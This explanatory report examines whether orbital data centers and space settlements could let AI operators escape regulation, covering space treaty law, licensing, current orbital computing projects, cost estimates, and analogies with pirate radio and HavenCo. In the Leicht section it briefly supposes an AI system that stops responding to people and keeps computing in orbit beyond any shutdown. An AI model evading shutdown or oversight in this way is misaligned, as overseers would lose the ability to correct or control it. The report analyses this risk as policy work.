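# Orbit and space settlements as regulatory havens for dangerous activities

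## How activity in space is regulated, and what escaping regulation would mean

A regulatory haven is a place where an activity restricted elsewhere can go on because no rule applies, the rules are lenient, or nobody can enforce them. Tax havens are the best-known example. Earth orbit became a candidate in November 2025, when a start-up first flew an AI chip of the kind used in data centers on the ground. The laboratories and settlements that companies hope to build in orbit, on the Moon and on Mars could also become havens.

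An orbital data center is a satellite, or a linked group of satellites, carrying computer chips that process data. Suppose a firm operates one and a government bans some of the computing it could do, such as running an AI model that gives real help with biological weapons or training models above a certain size. On the ground, officials could inspect the building, seize the chips or order the utility to cut the power. A satellite a few hundred kilometers up has no building or utility, and it crosses dozens of countries in a day. Whether the firm has escaped regulation depends on what counts as escape.

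Orbit could be a haven for prohibited computing in three senses. The law might be absent, because no state has authority over the satellite. It might be lenient, because the state with authority has looser rules than others, or because its officials license the rocket and the radio but never review the computing. Or it might be unenforceable, because the firm ignores a prohibition that clearly binds it and nobody can shut down the chips. Absent law would call for a new treaty, lenient law for new statutes in particular countries, and unenforceable law for some physical or commercial means of making the operator comply. Showing that orbit is not a haven in one of these senses does not rule out the other two.

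### Law in a place that no state owns

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 sets the basic law of space activities. Article II bars its more than 110 member states, including the United States, Russia and China, from acquiring outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body as national territory, whether by claim, use or occupation. Because law on Earth is mostly tied to territory, people commonly but mistakenly believe that space is lawless.

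The treaty instead ties law to objects and to the states responsible for them. Article VI makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including private ones, and requires private activities to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The treaty does not define the appropriate state, and lawyers dispute which one it is. Under Article VII, a state that launches an object, procures its launch, or lends its territory or facility for the launch counts as a launching state and is liable for damage the object causes to other states and their people. Under a separate 1972 convention, launching states are liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even without fault, but for damage in space only if there was fault. Under Article VIII, the launching state that lists the object in its register, known as the state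 of registry, keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it and anyone aboard.

The law treats ships on the high seas in much the same way. No state owns the water, and each ship is subject to the law of the state whose flag it flies.

National legislatures have built on Article VIII. American federal law on murder and assault applies aboard a spacecraft on the American registry. American patent law treats an invention made or used aboard a space object under American jurisdiction as made or used in the United States. On the International Space Station, each partner keeps jurisdiction over the modules it registers.

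The claim that no law applies is therefore the weakest version of the haven idea, at least for a satellite that some state has registered. But the treaty binds states, not companies. Article VI reaches a private operator only through the national law its government has passed, and a government that passes a weak law may put itself in breach while leaving its companies free. Jurisdiction is also only a power to make rules. A state can have full jurisdiction over a satellite but no rule about AI, or a rule that covers only computers on its own soil. The details of licensing matter because both of these problems come from lenient law.

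### One satellite and its permissions

If an American company's computing satellite is launched from Florida, the rocket company, not the satellite's owner, applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the launch license. FAA staff calculate the risk to people on the ground and in aircraft, require insurance, and review the payload for threats to public safety, national security and treaty obligations. They also limit the number of launches from each site. According to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study by Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, the site approvals then in force allowed 145 launches a year of Starship, the giant rocket SpaceX is developing.

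The satellite also needs radio frequencies, which in practice the operator seeks long before launch. Only governments can file for frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates them worldwide, so every operator needs a state to act for it. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) does this. As Smith (2026) explains in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, the commission assigns spectrum so that commercial users do not interfere with one another, and it sets deployment deadlines so that slow builders do not keep others from using the same frequencies. It also makes applicants show how they will avoid collisions and dispose of dead satellites. For many American satellites, the radio license is therefore the nearest thing to a general permit. An operator with customers abroad also needs market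 access, which is a state's permission for a foreign-licensed satellite to serve customers on its territory.

Registration usually follows the launch. The State Department enters the satellite in the American register, and the government reports its orbit and general function to the United Nations. If an object has several launching states, they agree which one registers it. Registration is clerical and involves no assessment of the satellite, but it determines which state has jurisdiction over it under Article VIII for as long as it remains in space.

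The next stage, the years of operation, matters most for the firm and government in the opening case. Mission authorization is approval of what a spacecraft will do, as distinct from its launch, its frequencies or its reentry. British and French law require a license for operating a spacecraft in orbit. American law developed piecemeal. One agency licenses satellites that photograph the Earth, the FCC oversees radio, and no agency has traditionally had a general power to approve everything else. In *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Tokos (2026) complains of "regulatory silos" in which the FCC handles spectrum, the FAA handles launches, a third agency protects the government's own satellite systems, and nobody coordinates a rigorous assessment of what companies propose. Tokos writes mainly about competition and inflated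 claims to investors, but the complaint applies equally to hazardous computing.

The last step is reentry, where an operator needs another FAA license to bring a capsule back intact. This gives the agency real leverage. Varda Space Industries, which processes drugs in orbit, had to leave its first capsule there months longer than planned, until the FAA let it land in Utah in February 2024. An orbital laboratory that had to bring samples home would need the same approval. An orbital data center would not, because it sends its results by radio and its satellites burn up in the atmosphere at the end of their lives, under a disposal plan that the FCC reviewed years earlier.

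By this point, the operator has completed many legal steps. But nobody designed these steps to check what a satellite computes, and in the United States an operator can in principle complete all of them without an official asking which models the chips will run.

### Orbital computing in late 2026

All orbital data centers so far are experimental, and most are small. Starcloud, the start-up behind the November 2025 flight, launched a 60-kilogram test satellite carrying a single H100, a data center chip from Nvidia. Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, reports that the company has since used the satellite to train one model, fine-tune another and run a version of Google's Gemini. Starcloud has booked rideshare flights in 2027 for two larger satellites of 8 kilowatts each, with American government agencies among the customers. Its long-term plan is for 88,000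 satellites and 20 gigawatts, more than a million times the 16 kilowatts it has booked. Part of the $250 million it raised in August 2026 is for launch capacity it has not yet secured.

Google's Project Suncatcher put a prototype satellite into orbit on October 1, 2026. According to Beals (2026), in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, Google built the satellite with the Earth-imaging company Planet and launched it on a SpaceX rideshare mission. It carries four of Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs. Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026) reports that the team has made contact with the satellite and will spend the following weeks measuring how radiation, temperature extremes and physical stress affect the chips. Google had planned two prototypes by early 2027. Larger constellations remain a research goal.

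SpaceX has by far the biggest plan, but it has not launched any of the satellites. It applied to the FCC in January 2026 to operate up to one million computing satellites, now called Starmind, and the commission approved the application on November 25, with deployment deadlines that run to 2040. Tom's Hardware reports that the first launch is targeted for the fourth quarter of 2027, with a significant scale-up in 2028, and that the first-generation satellite is wider than a Boeing 747 and carries 120 kilowatts of computing. NVIDIA is adapting its Vera Rubin NVL72 for these satellites. On the ground, that system fills a liquid-cooled rack with 72 AI chips. The space version is called Kyber Galaxy, and as of December 2026 its launch was still set for 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*. A million satellites of the first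 design would total 120 gigawatts, while Forethought cites forecasts of perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centers on the ground by 2030.

China has more computing satellites in orbit than these American projects combined. Zhejiang Lab, a nonprofit research institute in Hangzhou, leads the Three-Body Computing Constellation. It began with 12 satellites, added two on July 24, 2026, and aims for about 1,000 by around 2032, as 汪 and 盛 (2026) report in *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网*. By July 2026 the constellation had 20 AI models aboard, according to 蒋, 宁 and colleagues (2026) in *三体计算星座*, an article in China Youth Daily. The models perform tasks such as mapping water and spotting wildfires. In November 2025, one detected a fire in northwestern China during a routine imaging pass.

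The Chinese company ADA Space runs a related program called Star Compute. In *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network*, Deng (2026) describes a launch on October 14 and a plan for 2,800 satellites, about 1,000 of them in commercial service before 2030. Deng credits ADA Space with running Alibaba's Qwen3 language model in orbit, and Forethought credits Three-Body with the same, so the two programs apparently overlap in their first satellites. One of ADA Space's results comes close to the opening case because computing in orbit has effects on Earth. In April 2026 the company announced that a system had passed 19 technical tests. The system uses AI models aboard satellites to control intelligent agents on the ground.

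Smith cites a list from the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organization, of nine companies with plans for orbital data centers. Five are American and will need the FCC to approve their frequencies. So far, only SpaceX has received that approval. The other four are regulated primarily by other governments.

### What would have to happen for orbit to matter

Firms say they want to put data centers in orbit for the electricity. New data centers in many American regions wait up to five years for a grid connection. Forethought estimates that a solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and so keeps the Sun almost always in view, yields three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Google puts it at up to eight times. But launching the equipment is expensive. In May 2026, Forethought put the launch price at about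 $1,500 per kilogram and estimated that orbital data centers would match the cost of ground ones at around $100 per kilogram. The table gives Forethought's cost estimates for one gigawatt of computing over five years. Computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion of the total in every row.

| Where the computing is | Main assumptions | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Grid power | $37.6 billion |
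| Ground | Off-grid solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Ground | Off-grid power with full battery backup | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit | Launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit | Launch at $100 per kg, mass cut by 17% | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit | Launch at $50 per kg, mass cut by 54% | $30.3 billion |

The $100 figure depends on one rocket, Starship, which Forethought assumes will cost $90 million to build and $5 million to fly. If both stages last ten flights, each flight costs $14 million, or $93 per kilogram for a load of 150 tonnes. Starship had flown 11 times by early 2026, and SpaceX had reused a booster but never the upper stage. The orbital totals also account for failed chips, which nobody can replace. At a failure rate of 9% a year, 0.91⁵ or about 62% of the original computing power survives five years, so the operator pays to launch power and cooling equipment for many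 chips that will have failed.

NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, gives a much higher estimate for orbit. It uses a cost model by Andrew McCalip that excludes chips and puts a gigawatt at $135.6 billion in orbit and $16.6 billion on the ground. Without chips, Forethought's figures are about $9 billion in orbit, at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, and about $12 billion on the ground. The ground estimates are fairly close, but the orbital ones are far apart. Some of that gap comes from launch price, since McCalip's model uses $1,600 per kilogram. Yet even at $1 per kilogram the model gives $58.9 billion, because it assumes satellites as heavy and expensive as SpaceX's current internet satellites, in sunlight only 60% of the time. The sunlight figure looks too low for the orbits that firms propose.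 The hardware cost is harder to dismiss because, as Forethought concedes, no production line for data center satellites exists yet. Cheap rockets are probably necessary for orbital computing at scale, but they are not enough without cheap satellites.

Cooling seems to be less of an obstacle than is often claimed. A spacecraft can shed heat only by radiating it, and Tokos cites a calculation that a single orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators. At the 633 watts per square meter that Forethought computes for a panel at 20°C, that area would shed roughly 125 megawatts, about as much heat as a very large data center produces. One Starmind satellite at 120 kilowatts would need about 190 square meters. However, nobody has flown radiators of the weight that Forethought assumes, and ADA Space's October satellites are in orbit partly to test large deployable radiators.

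Forethought judges that orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030 but could take much of the new construction in the decade after. This forecast makes the large assumption that AI does not transform the economy first. The launches of autumn 2026 were demonstrations, which fits the forecast. Regulators can limit orbital computing through launch approvals, which are separate from AI policy. The FAA's approvals allowed 145 Starship flights a year, which Forethought estimates could lift about half a gigawatt of computing. At that rate, Starmind's 120 gigawatts would take 240 years to launch. Even in Forethought's slow scenario, SpaceX makes 1,095 launches in 2031, more than seven times what the approvals allowed.

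Forethought expects orbit to suit inference, which means running already-trained models, much better than training. Each inference request can be handled independently, so a modest satellite can answer it. Training a leading model requires synchronizing thousands of chips at every step, and today's laser links between satellites carry only 1 to 100 gigabits per second, which is orders of magnitude too little. Google hopes to reach one or two terabits per second by flying satellites in tight clusters. NSDPI instead expects training to come first, because training jobs tolerate delay. That argument concerns delay between the satellite and its users, and doesn't address the traffic among chips, which is the obstacle to large training runs. Starcloud has already done a small training run in orbit, and ADA Space intends to use 400 of its 2,800 satellites for training.

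If the government in the opening case limits the training of the largest models, moving to orbit would do little to help developers evade the limit this decade. Limits on what people may do with a finished model would be easier to evade, because a few satellites could be enough to run it, and inspecting them before launch might reveal nothing. To protect models from theft, Forethought suggests that operators launch satellites without the model on board and send it up later over an encrypted link. An operator could use the same method to hide a model from its licensing authority.

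## The case that space will shelter dangerous work

People who expect orbit to become a haven often start from the premise that governments have power over AI because they can reach the buildings it runs in. Leicht (2026), who writes about AI policy, gives the fullest version of this argument in the essay *Escape velocity*. Leicht accepts that American courts and agencies would keep legal authority over an American company's satellites, but thinks they would lose the practical means to use it, and that most other governments would lose much of their influence.

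### The last physical hold on AI

Officials cannot seize an AI model the way they can seize a factory, and the companies that run models can move much of their business abroad. But in Leicht's words, "a search engine can run to Ireland, but the datacenter stays here". Anyone who controls a data center's site or electricity can therefore make demands of its owner. A town can refuse planning permission, and a state can pass an AI law knowing that the company would have to give up its chips to escape it. A foreign government can host data centers in return for guaranteed access to American AI. In an emergency, troops can enter the building or shut down the power station.

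Governments also have leverage over AI companies through their employees and customers, but Leicht expects it to weaken. California can regulate AI because developers work there, and New York and the European Union can because developers want to sell there. As AI agents take over research, companies will depend less on scarce employees. They are also coming to rely on fewer customers, who pay more for the best models, so the threat of losing a consumer market will matter less. Data centers would then be governments' main remaining source of leverage.

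Local opposition can block or delay a project that needs a building site. Tsui and Martin (2026), in *The earthly limits of data centre resistance*, cite a count of 48 American data center projects, representing $156 billion in investment, that coordinated local opposition blocked or stalled in 2025. Residents mainly object to higher bills, noise and pollution, but some object to what the computers will do. Ypsilanti Township in Michigan opposed a data center that would serve nuclear research at Los Alamos. A township has no general say over nuclear research, but this one did because the research needed a building there. Tsui and Martin add that policymakers' power to regulate has the same earthly limits as local opposition.

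### After launch

Leicht assumes the engineering succeeds, so that in the 2030s orbit becomes a very attractive place to run finished models and a possible, if marginal, place to train them. Data centers on the ground would gradually lose importance as their chips wore out and companies put the replacements in orbit. Eventually the industry might have little left on Earth except launch sites and ground stations.

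American officials could still sue the company, and Congress could legislate, but Leicht imagines two emergencies in which this may not be enough. In one, a company believes it is about to create superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and ignores the government's orders. In the other, the AI system stops responding to people. On the ground, officials could cut the power in both cases, but in orbit they would have to try to shoot down their own industry's satellites or "hope the legal entity still cares about injunctions". An injunction would not help if the company had lost control of its system.

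Officials could also seize the ground stations, since a satellite that cannot reach its customers earns nothing. Leicht thinks this would hurt the owner and reduce traffic for a while. But an operator with a backup station could carry on, and an AI running on the satellites could keep computing without any station. Officials would still have strong control over future launches, which a company needs to replace worn-out satellites, but little control over the hardware already in orbit. Leicht therefore wants governments to require a remote shutdown system before large constellations fly.

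Far fewer governments would have any say over launches. SpaceX launches Starship from Starbase, its 1.5-square-mile company town in southern Texas. Starbase has about 500 residents and more than 4,000 SpaceX workers, and its mayor is a SpaceX executive. Leicht expects power over AI to concentrate in a few such places and in the FAA and the FCC, neither of which Congress created to oversee AI. Opponents of orbital data centers would have to persuade the US Senate instead of a county board, and Leicht thinks national politicians can more easily put security and the economy ahead of public unrest.

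Orbit would therefore shelter a company from some governments more than others. Before launch, the American government might have more control over orbital computing than over computing on the ground, where it shares power with states, counties and foreign host countries. But companies could launch from abroad, and Leicht thinks some might do so partly to escape American control. Norway, Sweden, Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and Australia are well placed for launches to the sunlit orbits that data centers need, and companies could choose among them based on which offered favorable terms.

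### Gaps in the law

Leicht's argument would hold even if everyone agreed on which law applied. Other writers think the law is missing or unclear, and orbital computing has begun to raise the question of which law applies in practice. The Lowy Institute's *The cloud is moving into orbit* (2026) describes an orbital cloud service that Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications has put into regular operation. Users submit tasks, deploy software and get results, and the university says it has more than 100 users so far. On a larger network, a job might start with data from one country's satellite, run on a processor owned by a company in a second country, and send its results down through a ground station in a third.

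Vishal Sharma, an AI governance advocate, argues in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) that computing in orbit could escape every regulator involved. Sharma's example is a data breach aboard an American satellite 500 kilometers up. The United States has jurisdiction over the hardware, while India's or Europe's privacy law covers its residents' data. A court on Earth cannot seize the server, and no treaty obliges the United States to enforce other countries' privacy laws. Sharma calls such satellites "Legal Ghost Ships", "beyond the reach of any democratic audit or subpoena".

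Two bodies of law apply in Sharma's example, despite the "legal vacuum" in the title. The difficulty is that the foreign regulator cannot enforce its own law. Article VI of the treaty gives the duty of supervision to the appropriate state. Sharma says this is the launching state, but it may be a different country.

In a commentary for the Atlantic Council think tank, *In space, everyone can hear you stream*, LaRivee and Petit (2026) come closest to saying that no law applies. They reason that the Outer Space Treaty covers launched objects and nobody launches data, so no legal framework settles who owns data in orbit, how companies may use it or where it may go. They warn that the skies "could become a tax haven for data", where companies could train models on personal information without clear oversight.

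Foreign investment could make it still harder to tell who controls the data. Gulf funds reportedly bought $15 billion to $17 billion of shares in SpaceX's public offering, and Gulf money also reaches Chinese space companies. LaRivee and Petit say that these stakes alone do not give the investors control. But they imagine a Gulf-backed company that sends data across both an American constellation and a Chinese one, where only an opaque private contract governs how the data move.

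Another possibility is that some state's law does apply, but the operator chooses the state. Muhammad Rabeet Ali of the University of London calls this "orbital regulatory arbitrage" in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026). Ali worries that the law governing the world's data will depend on where operators choose to register their satellites, not on where the users are.

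American patent law extends to satellites registered in the United States, but it already has a gap of this kind. According to *These Are Not the Droids You're Looking For (They're Registered in Panama)*, an article from the patent law firm MBHB, a company does not infringe a patented process if it carries out even one step on a satellite registered abroad. The article calls this exception "ripe for exploitation" by companies that register their satellites in a convenient country, as shipowners do with their ships.

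Parts of the technology industry share the concern. *Space-based Data Centers*, an article on the industry policy site Disruptive Competition Project, explains that Americans have generally assumed that rules for activities on the ground also apply in space. In practice, regulators could not apply or enforce many of those rules there. The article recommends that Congress prevent flags of convenience in space and put one agency in charge of new activities such as orbital computing. It also proposes letting regulators grant exceptions from rules they cannot practically enforce in space, which would replace some unenforceable rules with lenient ones.

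One proposed remedy could widen the gap. Bloomberg Law's *'Digital Flag State' Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* sets out a rule under which data would be subject only to the law of the satellite's flag state from the time they leave the ground antenna until they return to Earth. For a US-licensed satellite, this would settle which privacy and export rules apply. But if operators could also choose their flag freely, the rule would let them choose which law governs their data, which is the power Ali fears.

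### What companies might want

Some people suspect that companies are going to orbit for reasons beyond electricity. In an online discussion of Forethought's study, one commenter suggested that operators want to do business with anyone on Earth from a place where only a military strike could stop them. Such an operator could get around many laws, including AI regulation, and would have a great deal of political power.

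A commenter who had spent half a lifetime at sea argued that shipping companies get around flag states all the time. The commenter was replying to an objection that a data center in international waters would still come under the law of its flag. Poorer countries compete to offer the most permissive rules, the commenter said, and owners move a ship to another flag when a state tries to hold them to account. By this account, what crews do in mid-ocean also goes mostly unseen. The commenter thought it even less likely that a place like Bermuda would learn to detect illegal activity inside a satellite that an American company had registered there.

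Elon Musk's public statements support a narrower motive. In a February 2026 interview, *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*, Patel asked whether companies would go to orbit only after covering Nevada in solar panels. "Try getting the permits for that," Musk replied. When Patel concluded that space was "really a regulatory play", Musk answered that computing was easier to expand in space and cited the extra solar energy. Musk also said that xAI, an AI company that has since merged with SpaceX, ran into permit problems in Tennessee and built a power plant a few miles away in Mississippi. xAI did cross a state border to get away from a regulator, but the permits were for a power plant, and Musk did not complain about AI rules in this exchange.

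Christenson (2026), in *Inside the race to build AI data centers in space*, similarly lists the absence of city councils as one of orbit's main attractions. A company that moved there only to avoid planning disputes would also escape every other control that depends on physical access. Christenson raises the popular form of this worry by asking what happens if people cannot unplug a solar-powered AI.

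Leicht sees political pressure as one of the two main forces pushing the industry into orbit, along with the speed and predictability of building satellites in factories. A company that moves its data centers from one democracy to another can face the same opposition, and moving to an autocracy brings the risk of export controls and regional unrest. Leicht expects the industry to find any way around these obstacles that exists, because so much money is at stake.

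A company might also become too powerful for its government to control, even without planning to. Tokos cites researchers who compare SpaceX with the chartered trading companies of the 17th century, which used gaps in regulation to dominate critical infrastructure and influence diplomacy. Those companies held charters from their own governments, so the comparison suggests that a state could have authority over a company but rely on it too heavily to use that authority.

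### Countries that would rent their computing

Poorer countries have more reason to fear that a foreign government will control orbital computing than that no government will. Supporters of orbital data centers say that developing countries could buy computing from orbit instead of paying to build their own data centers. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* (2026) rejects this argument, citing the conflict between the United States and Iran, during which commercial satellite operators stopped selling images of the region under pressure from the American government. A country that relied on another's orbital data centers could lose access in the same way.

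A customer of a foreign data center on the ground runs a similar risk, but countries that host data centers have bargaining power. Leicht has long advised middle powers to host American computing in return for lasting access to it. If companies can build in orbit instead, a host that asks for too much will lose the project. Southeast Asia could lose projects this way. *Southeast Asia's AI Data Centre Advantage* (Trajano and Tsyrulneva, 2026) describes Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam as one of the world's fastest-growing data center hubs, yet the region is not involved in the first orbital projects.

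In JURIST, Sharma calls the likely result "a new form of digital dependency" and extends the argument to the Moon. Future settlements there would rely on orbital AI to regulate oxygen, navigate and allocate supplies, so whoever ran the satellites could threaten settlers' lives by cutting off access.

The halt in imagery sales is good evidence that foreign customers are vulnerable, and also evidence that a home government can change what satellite operators do without touching a satellite. In another example, from the Lowy Institute article, SpaceX, Blue Origin, Stoke Space and Starcloud withdrew from a French space summit in September 2026, and French officials said the Trump administration had pressed them to. Leicht worries about companies that are determined to resist, and neither episode involved one.

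### What each version would have to show

The versions of this case rest on different causes, and some conflict. If no law applied in orbit, a company would have no reason to look for a lenient state. If Leicht is right, officials would still be unable to switch anything off even if a treaty settled every question of jurisdiction. The developing-country argument depends on powerful states being able to control their companies' satellites, which Leicht doubts they could do in the worst emergencies.

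| Version | Who puts it forward | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| No law covers data in orbit | LaRivee and Petit | Existing data and AI laws do not apply to processing in orbit, even when the company and its customers are on the ground |
| Several laws apply, but foreign regulators cannot enforce theirs | JURIST | Regulators need access to the satellite itself and cannot get records or compliance from the company's offices |
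| Operators choose a lenient state | Ali, in Legal Theory Blog; Disruptive Competition Project | A company can register its satellites in such a state, and doing so frees it from the laws of its home country and its customers' countries |
| Law applies, but nobody can stop the chips | Leicht | An operator would defy its government or lose control of its system, and officials could not disable the satellites without attacking them |
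| Foreign customers become dependent | The Space Review | Those countries would have no adequate computing on the ground and too little bargaining power to secure access |

A suspicious motive would not establish any of these, since a company may want to escape regulation and fail.

Leicht's emergencies require enough chips in orbit to run a powerful AI system independently of the ground, but a gap in the law could matter as soon as an operator has a handful of satellites.

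## The case that operators stay within the law's reach

People who doubt that orbit will become a haven argue that even if nobody can reach a satellite, the law can still reach the company that controls it. That company has directors, engineers, bank accounts, factories and paying customers on Earth. A court can fine the company, freeze its accounts, or jail an executive who refuses to send a shutdown command.

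### Leverage on the ground

Much of this case comes from online discussions of a study in which Forethought warned that AI developers might "exploit jurisdictional ambiguities" in orbit. One commenter disputed the claim that only a military strike could stop an orbital operator, listing fines, sanctions and legal action against the individuals in charge as ordinary alternatives. SpaceX is an American company, so its satellites would presumably stay under American federal law. The American government would also have a reason to enforce that law, because the Outer Space Treaty makes it answerable for the company's satellites. The commenter expected legislators to close the obvious loopholes if orbital computing became important.

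SpaceX has a lot to lose on the ground. LaRivee and Petit put its public offering at $85 billion, and its shareholders would suffer from any serious sanction. It also sells Starlink, its satellite internet service, in well over 100 countries, which gives foreign governments some leverage too. Brazil used that leverage in August 2024, when a Supreme Court judge froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to secure fines owed by the social network X, which Elon Musk also owned. Starlink at first refused to block X for its Brazilian customers while the freeze lasted, but gave in within days. The judge had no power over the satellites, but Starlink had accounts and paying customers in Brazil. A company with neither would have had less reason to obey.

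Secrecy is a harder problem. The former seafarer doubted that Bermuda could detect wrongdoing inside a satellite, and was told that a data center is useful only if it communicates with Earth. If a satellite sent out spam, recipients could complain to the state that registered it, or a government could cut off the downlink. This works for spam and fraud because the victims notice, but it works less well for an AI model that helps someone design a biological weapon. The user has no reason to complain, and an encrypted answer looks like any other traffic to anyone watching the link.

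### Fewer regulators to choose from

An operator could still look for a lenient jurisdiction. The commenter who listed the ordinary means of pressure was somewhat worried about this, but pointed out that an AI company can already do the same with data centers on land. Orbit would add to the problem only if it made a lenient jurisdiction easier to find.

A commenter in another discussion of the Forethought study argued that moving to orbit makes it harder to avoid regulation. On land, a company can choose among many countries, including places where nobody lives near the site or where local regulators care more about the company's money than about the neighbors. In orbit, it needs a launch and radio frequencies, and for those "you basically only have one choice". Europe or India might one day launch more often under looser rules, but the commenter thought this unlikely. Regulators may also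 become stricter as orbits get crowded and scientists learn more about how burning satellites affect the upper atmosphere. A company that mainly wanted to avoid permits might do better on uninhabited land or at sea.

The evidence supports this for large-scale launches. Forethought puts Starship's closest competitors three to five years behind. China's Long March 9 is due to fly in 2030 at the earliest, and the European, Japanese and Indian space agencies have no comparable program. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes, compared with 150 or more for Starship, and the company has shelved work on a reusable upper stage. Blue Origin is American in any case, as are Stoke Space and Rocket Lab, which are developing smaller reusable rockets.

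SpaceX could not freely move its rocket to another country. American export rules classify launch rockets as munitions, so a company needs government permission to send one abroad or share its technical data with foreign engineers. An American company also needs an FAA license to launch from foreign soil. One commenter doubted that the government would ever let SpaceX leave the American sphere of influence. These controls weaken Leicht's suggestion that companies could choose among Norway, Australia and other launch sites according to the terms on offer, because a company could do so freely only if the American government did not control its rocket.

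The argument is less convincing for radio frequencies, since any government can file for them, and for the few small satellites that might be enough to run a prohibited model, since many rockets can carry them. China is another option for launches of any size, though a company that went there would come under another powerful regulator.

### Pirate radio

Other businesses have tried to escape the law by leaving a country's territory while still serving the people in it. In the early 1960s the BBC had a legal monopoly on British radio and played little pop music. Entrepreneurs put transmitters on ships and abandoned wartime forts, hoping to stay outside British waters, which then ended three miles from the coast. Robertson, in *The Suppression of Pirate Radio Broadcasting*, dates the first such station off northern Europe to 1958 and counts as many as eleven in the mid-1960s. The stations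 earned their money from advertising. Grimmelmann (2012), in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, cites an estimate that one of them, Radio London, took in more than £1 million in 1966.

Some stations were not far enough offshore to escape existing law. Roy Bates, a former army major, ran Radio Essex from a fort a mile and a half offshore, and in November 1966 a court fined him £100 for broadcasting without a license. He moved the equipment to Roughs Tower, another fort about seven miles out. The government needed a new law to deal with stations beyond the territorial limit.

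The UK Parliament responded with the *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967*, under which the people a station depended on could be imprisoned for up to two years. The law could be enforced without boarding a ship. British subjects committed an offense if they operated a transmitter on the high seas, even aboard a foreign ship. Most of the other offenses covered anyone who acted from Britain. A similar law could target the people that orbital computing depends on.

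| Whom the 1967 Act covered | What they did | Nearest equivalent for an orbital data center |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | Operated the transmitter | Staff who control the satellites |
| Suppliers and carriers | Provided or repaired equipment, or took food, fuel or people to the station | Chip makers, satellite builders and launch companies |
| Performers and record suppliers | Provided material for broadcast | Developers who provide AI models |
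| Advertisers | Paid for airtime | Customers who buy computing |
| Company officers | Agreed to their company's offense or allowed it through neglect | Directors of any of these companies |

In its advertising ban, Parliament treated advertising as taking place wherever people received the broadcast, so an advertiser could not argue that the offense had happened at sea. If a station suggested that a company had paid for a program, the law presumed the company had, unless it proved otherwise. Even printing a station's schedule was an offense. The defenses for people who carried goods or passengers to a station were narrow and mainly covered rescue and medical help.

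The Act came into force in August 1967 and drove most of the stations off the air, according to Grimmelmann. The BBC launched its own pop station that September, which gave listeners a legal alternative and probably discouraged new pirates. Still, the episode is good evidence that a government can close an offshore business without sending anyone out to it.

Radio Caroline, the best-known station, still broadcast from ships outside the limit for about two more decades. The Act did not cover a station with a foreign crew and foreign supplies, and even before it passed, Radio Caroline seemed to be preparing to bring in supplies from Holland. Other countries also needed their own laws. Hansard (1964), the record of debates in the British Parliament, lists 1962 laws in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden that punished financial or technical support for offshore stations. Ireland passed its *Broadcasting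 (Offences) Act, 1968* a year after the British one. Controls on land were still not enough. *Sinking the radio pirates*, a study of British policy from 1964 to 1991, finds that governments first controlled activities within Britain's borders and later turned to regulation at sea.

Before launch, an orbital operator would be easier to stop than a pirate radio station. Anyone could buy an old ship and a transmitter, but few companies can launch a satellite, and governments license all of them. After launch, the operator would be harder to stop. A satellite has no crew and gets its power from the Sun, so it doesn't need the regular deliveries of food and fuel that a radio ship did. A ban on supplies might therefore have no effect until the hardware wore out. Forethought assumes the hardware lasts five years.

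British officials could also identify a pirate station's advertisers by listening to it. A data center's customers are private, and some operators would have no outside customers because they would use the computing themselves. One pirate station playing pop music for 20 years did Britain little harm, so a law that closed most of the others was a success. But if the banned activity is running a model that gives real help with biological weapons, one remaining operator could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

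The 1967 Act supports the commenter's expectation that legislators would close loopholes, but it came three years after Radio Caroline went on the air. With a similar delay, a satellite launched at the start of that period would be more than halfway through its working life by the time the law caught up.

### HavenCo

Bates declared Roughs Tower the independent Principality of Sealand in September 1967, with himself as prince. In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs opened a company there called HavenCo, in an attempt to put computers beyond the law. It rented out servers for material that was illegal or unwelcome elsewhere. It banned spam, hacking and child pornography, but welcomed gambling sites and companies that wanted to keep records away from subpoenas. One founder, Ryan Lackey, told *Wired* that within ten years the company would have servers "on the moon, and on orbiting satellites".

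HavenCo's founders projected that revenue would reach as much as $65 million by the end of the third year. Grimmelmann found that the company had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites, and barely covered its running costs. The company that provided HavenCo's cable connection went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, and the satellite link it used instead was about as fast as a good home connection. Lackey estimated that HavenCo's hosting cost ten times as much as comparable hosting on land.

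HavenCo was also selling a kind of protection that most customers could not use. As Grimmelmann explains, a court with authority over a company can order it to produce any email it controls, wherever the server is, and can punish it for refusing. An admiring magazine article had imagined a company called MacroMaxx that kept its email on Sealand, out of reach of an official with a subpoena. To be safe, MacroMaxx would have to move its people and business offshore along with its data. One real HavenCo customer, which sold unauthorized software to speed up IBM computers, eventually had to settle a lawsuit on land.

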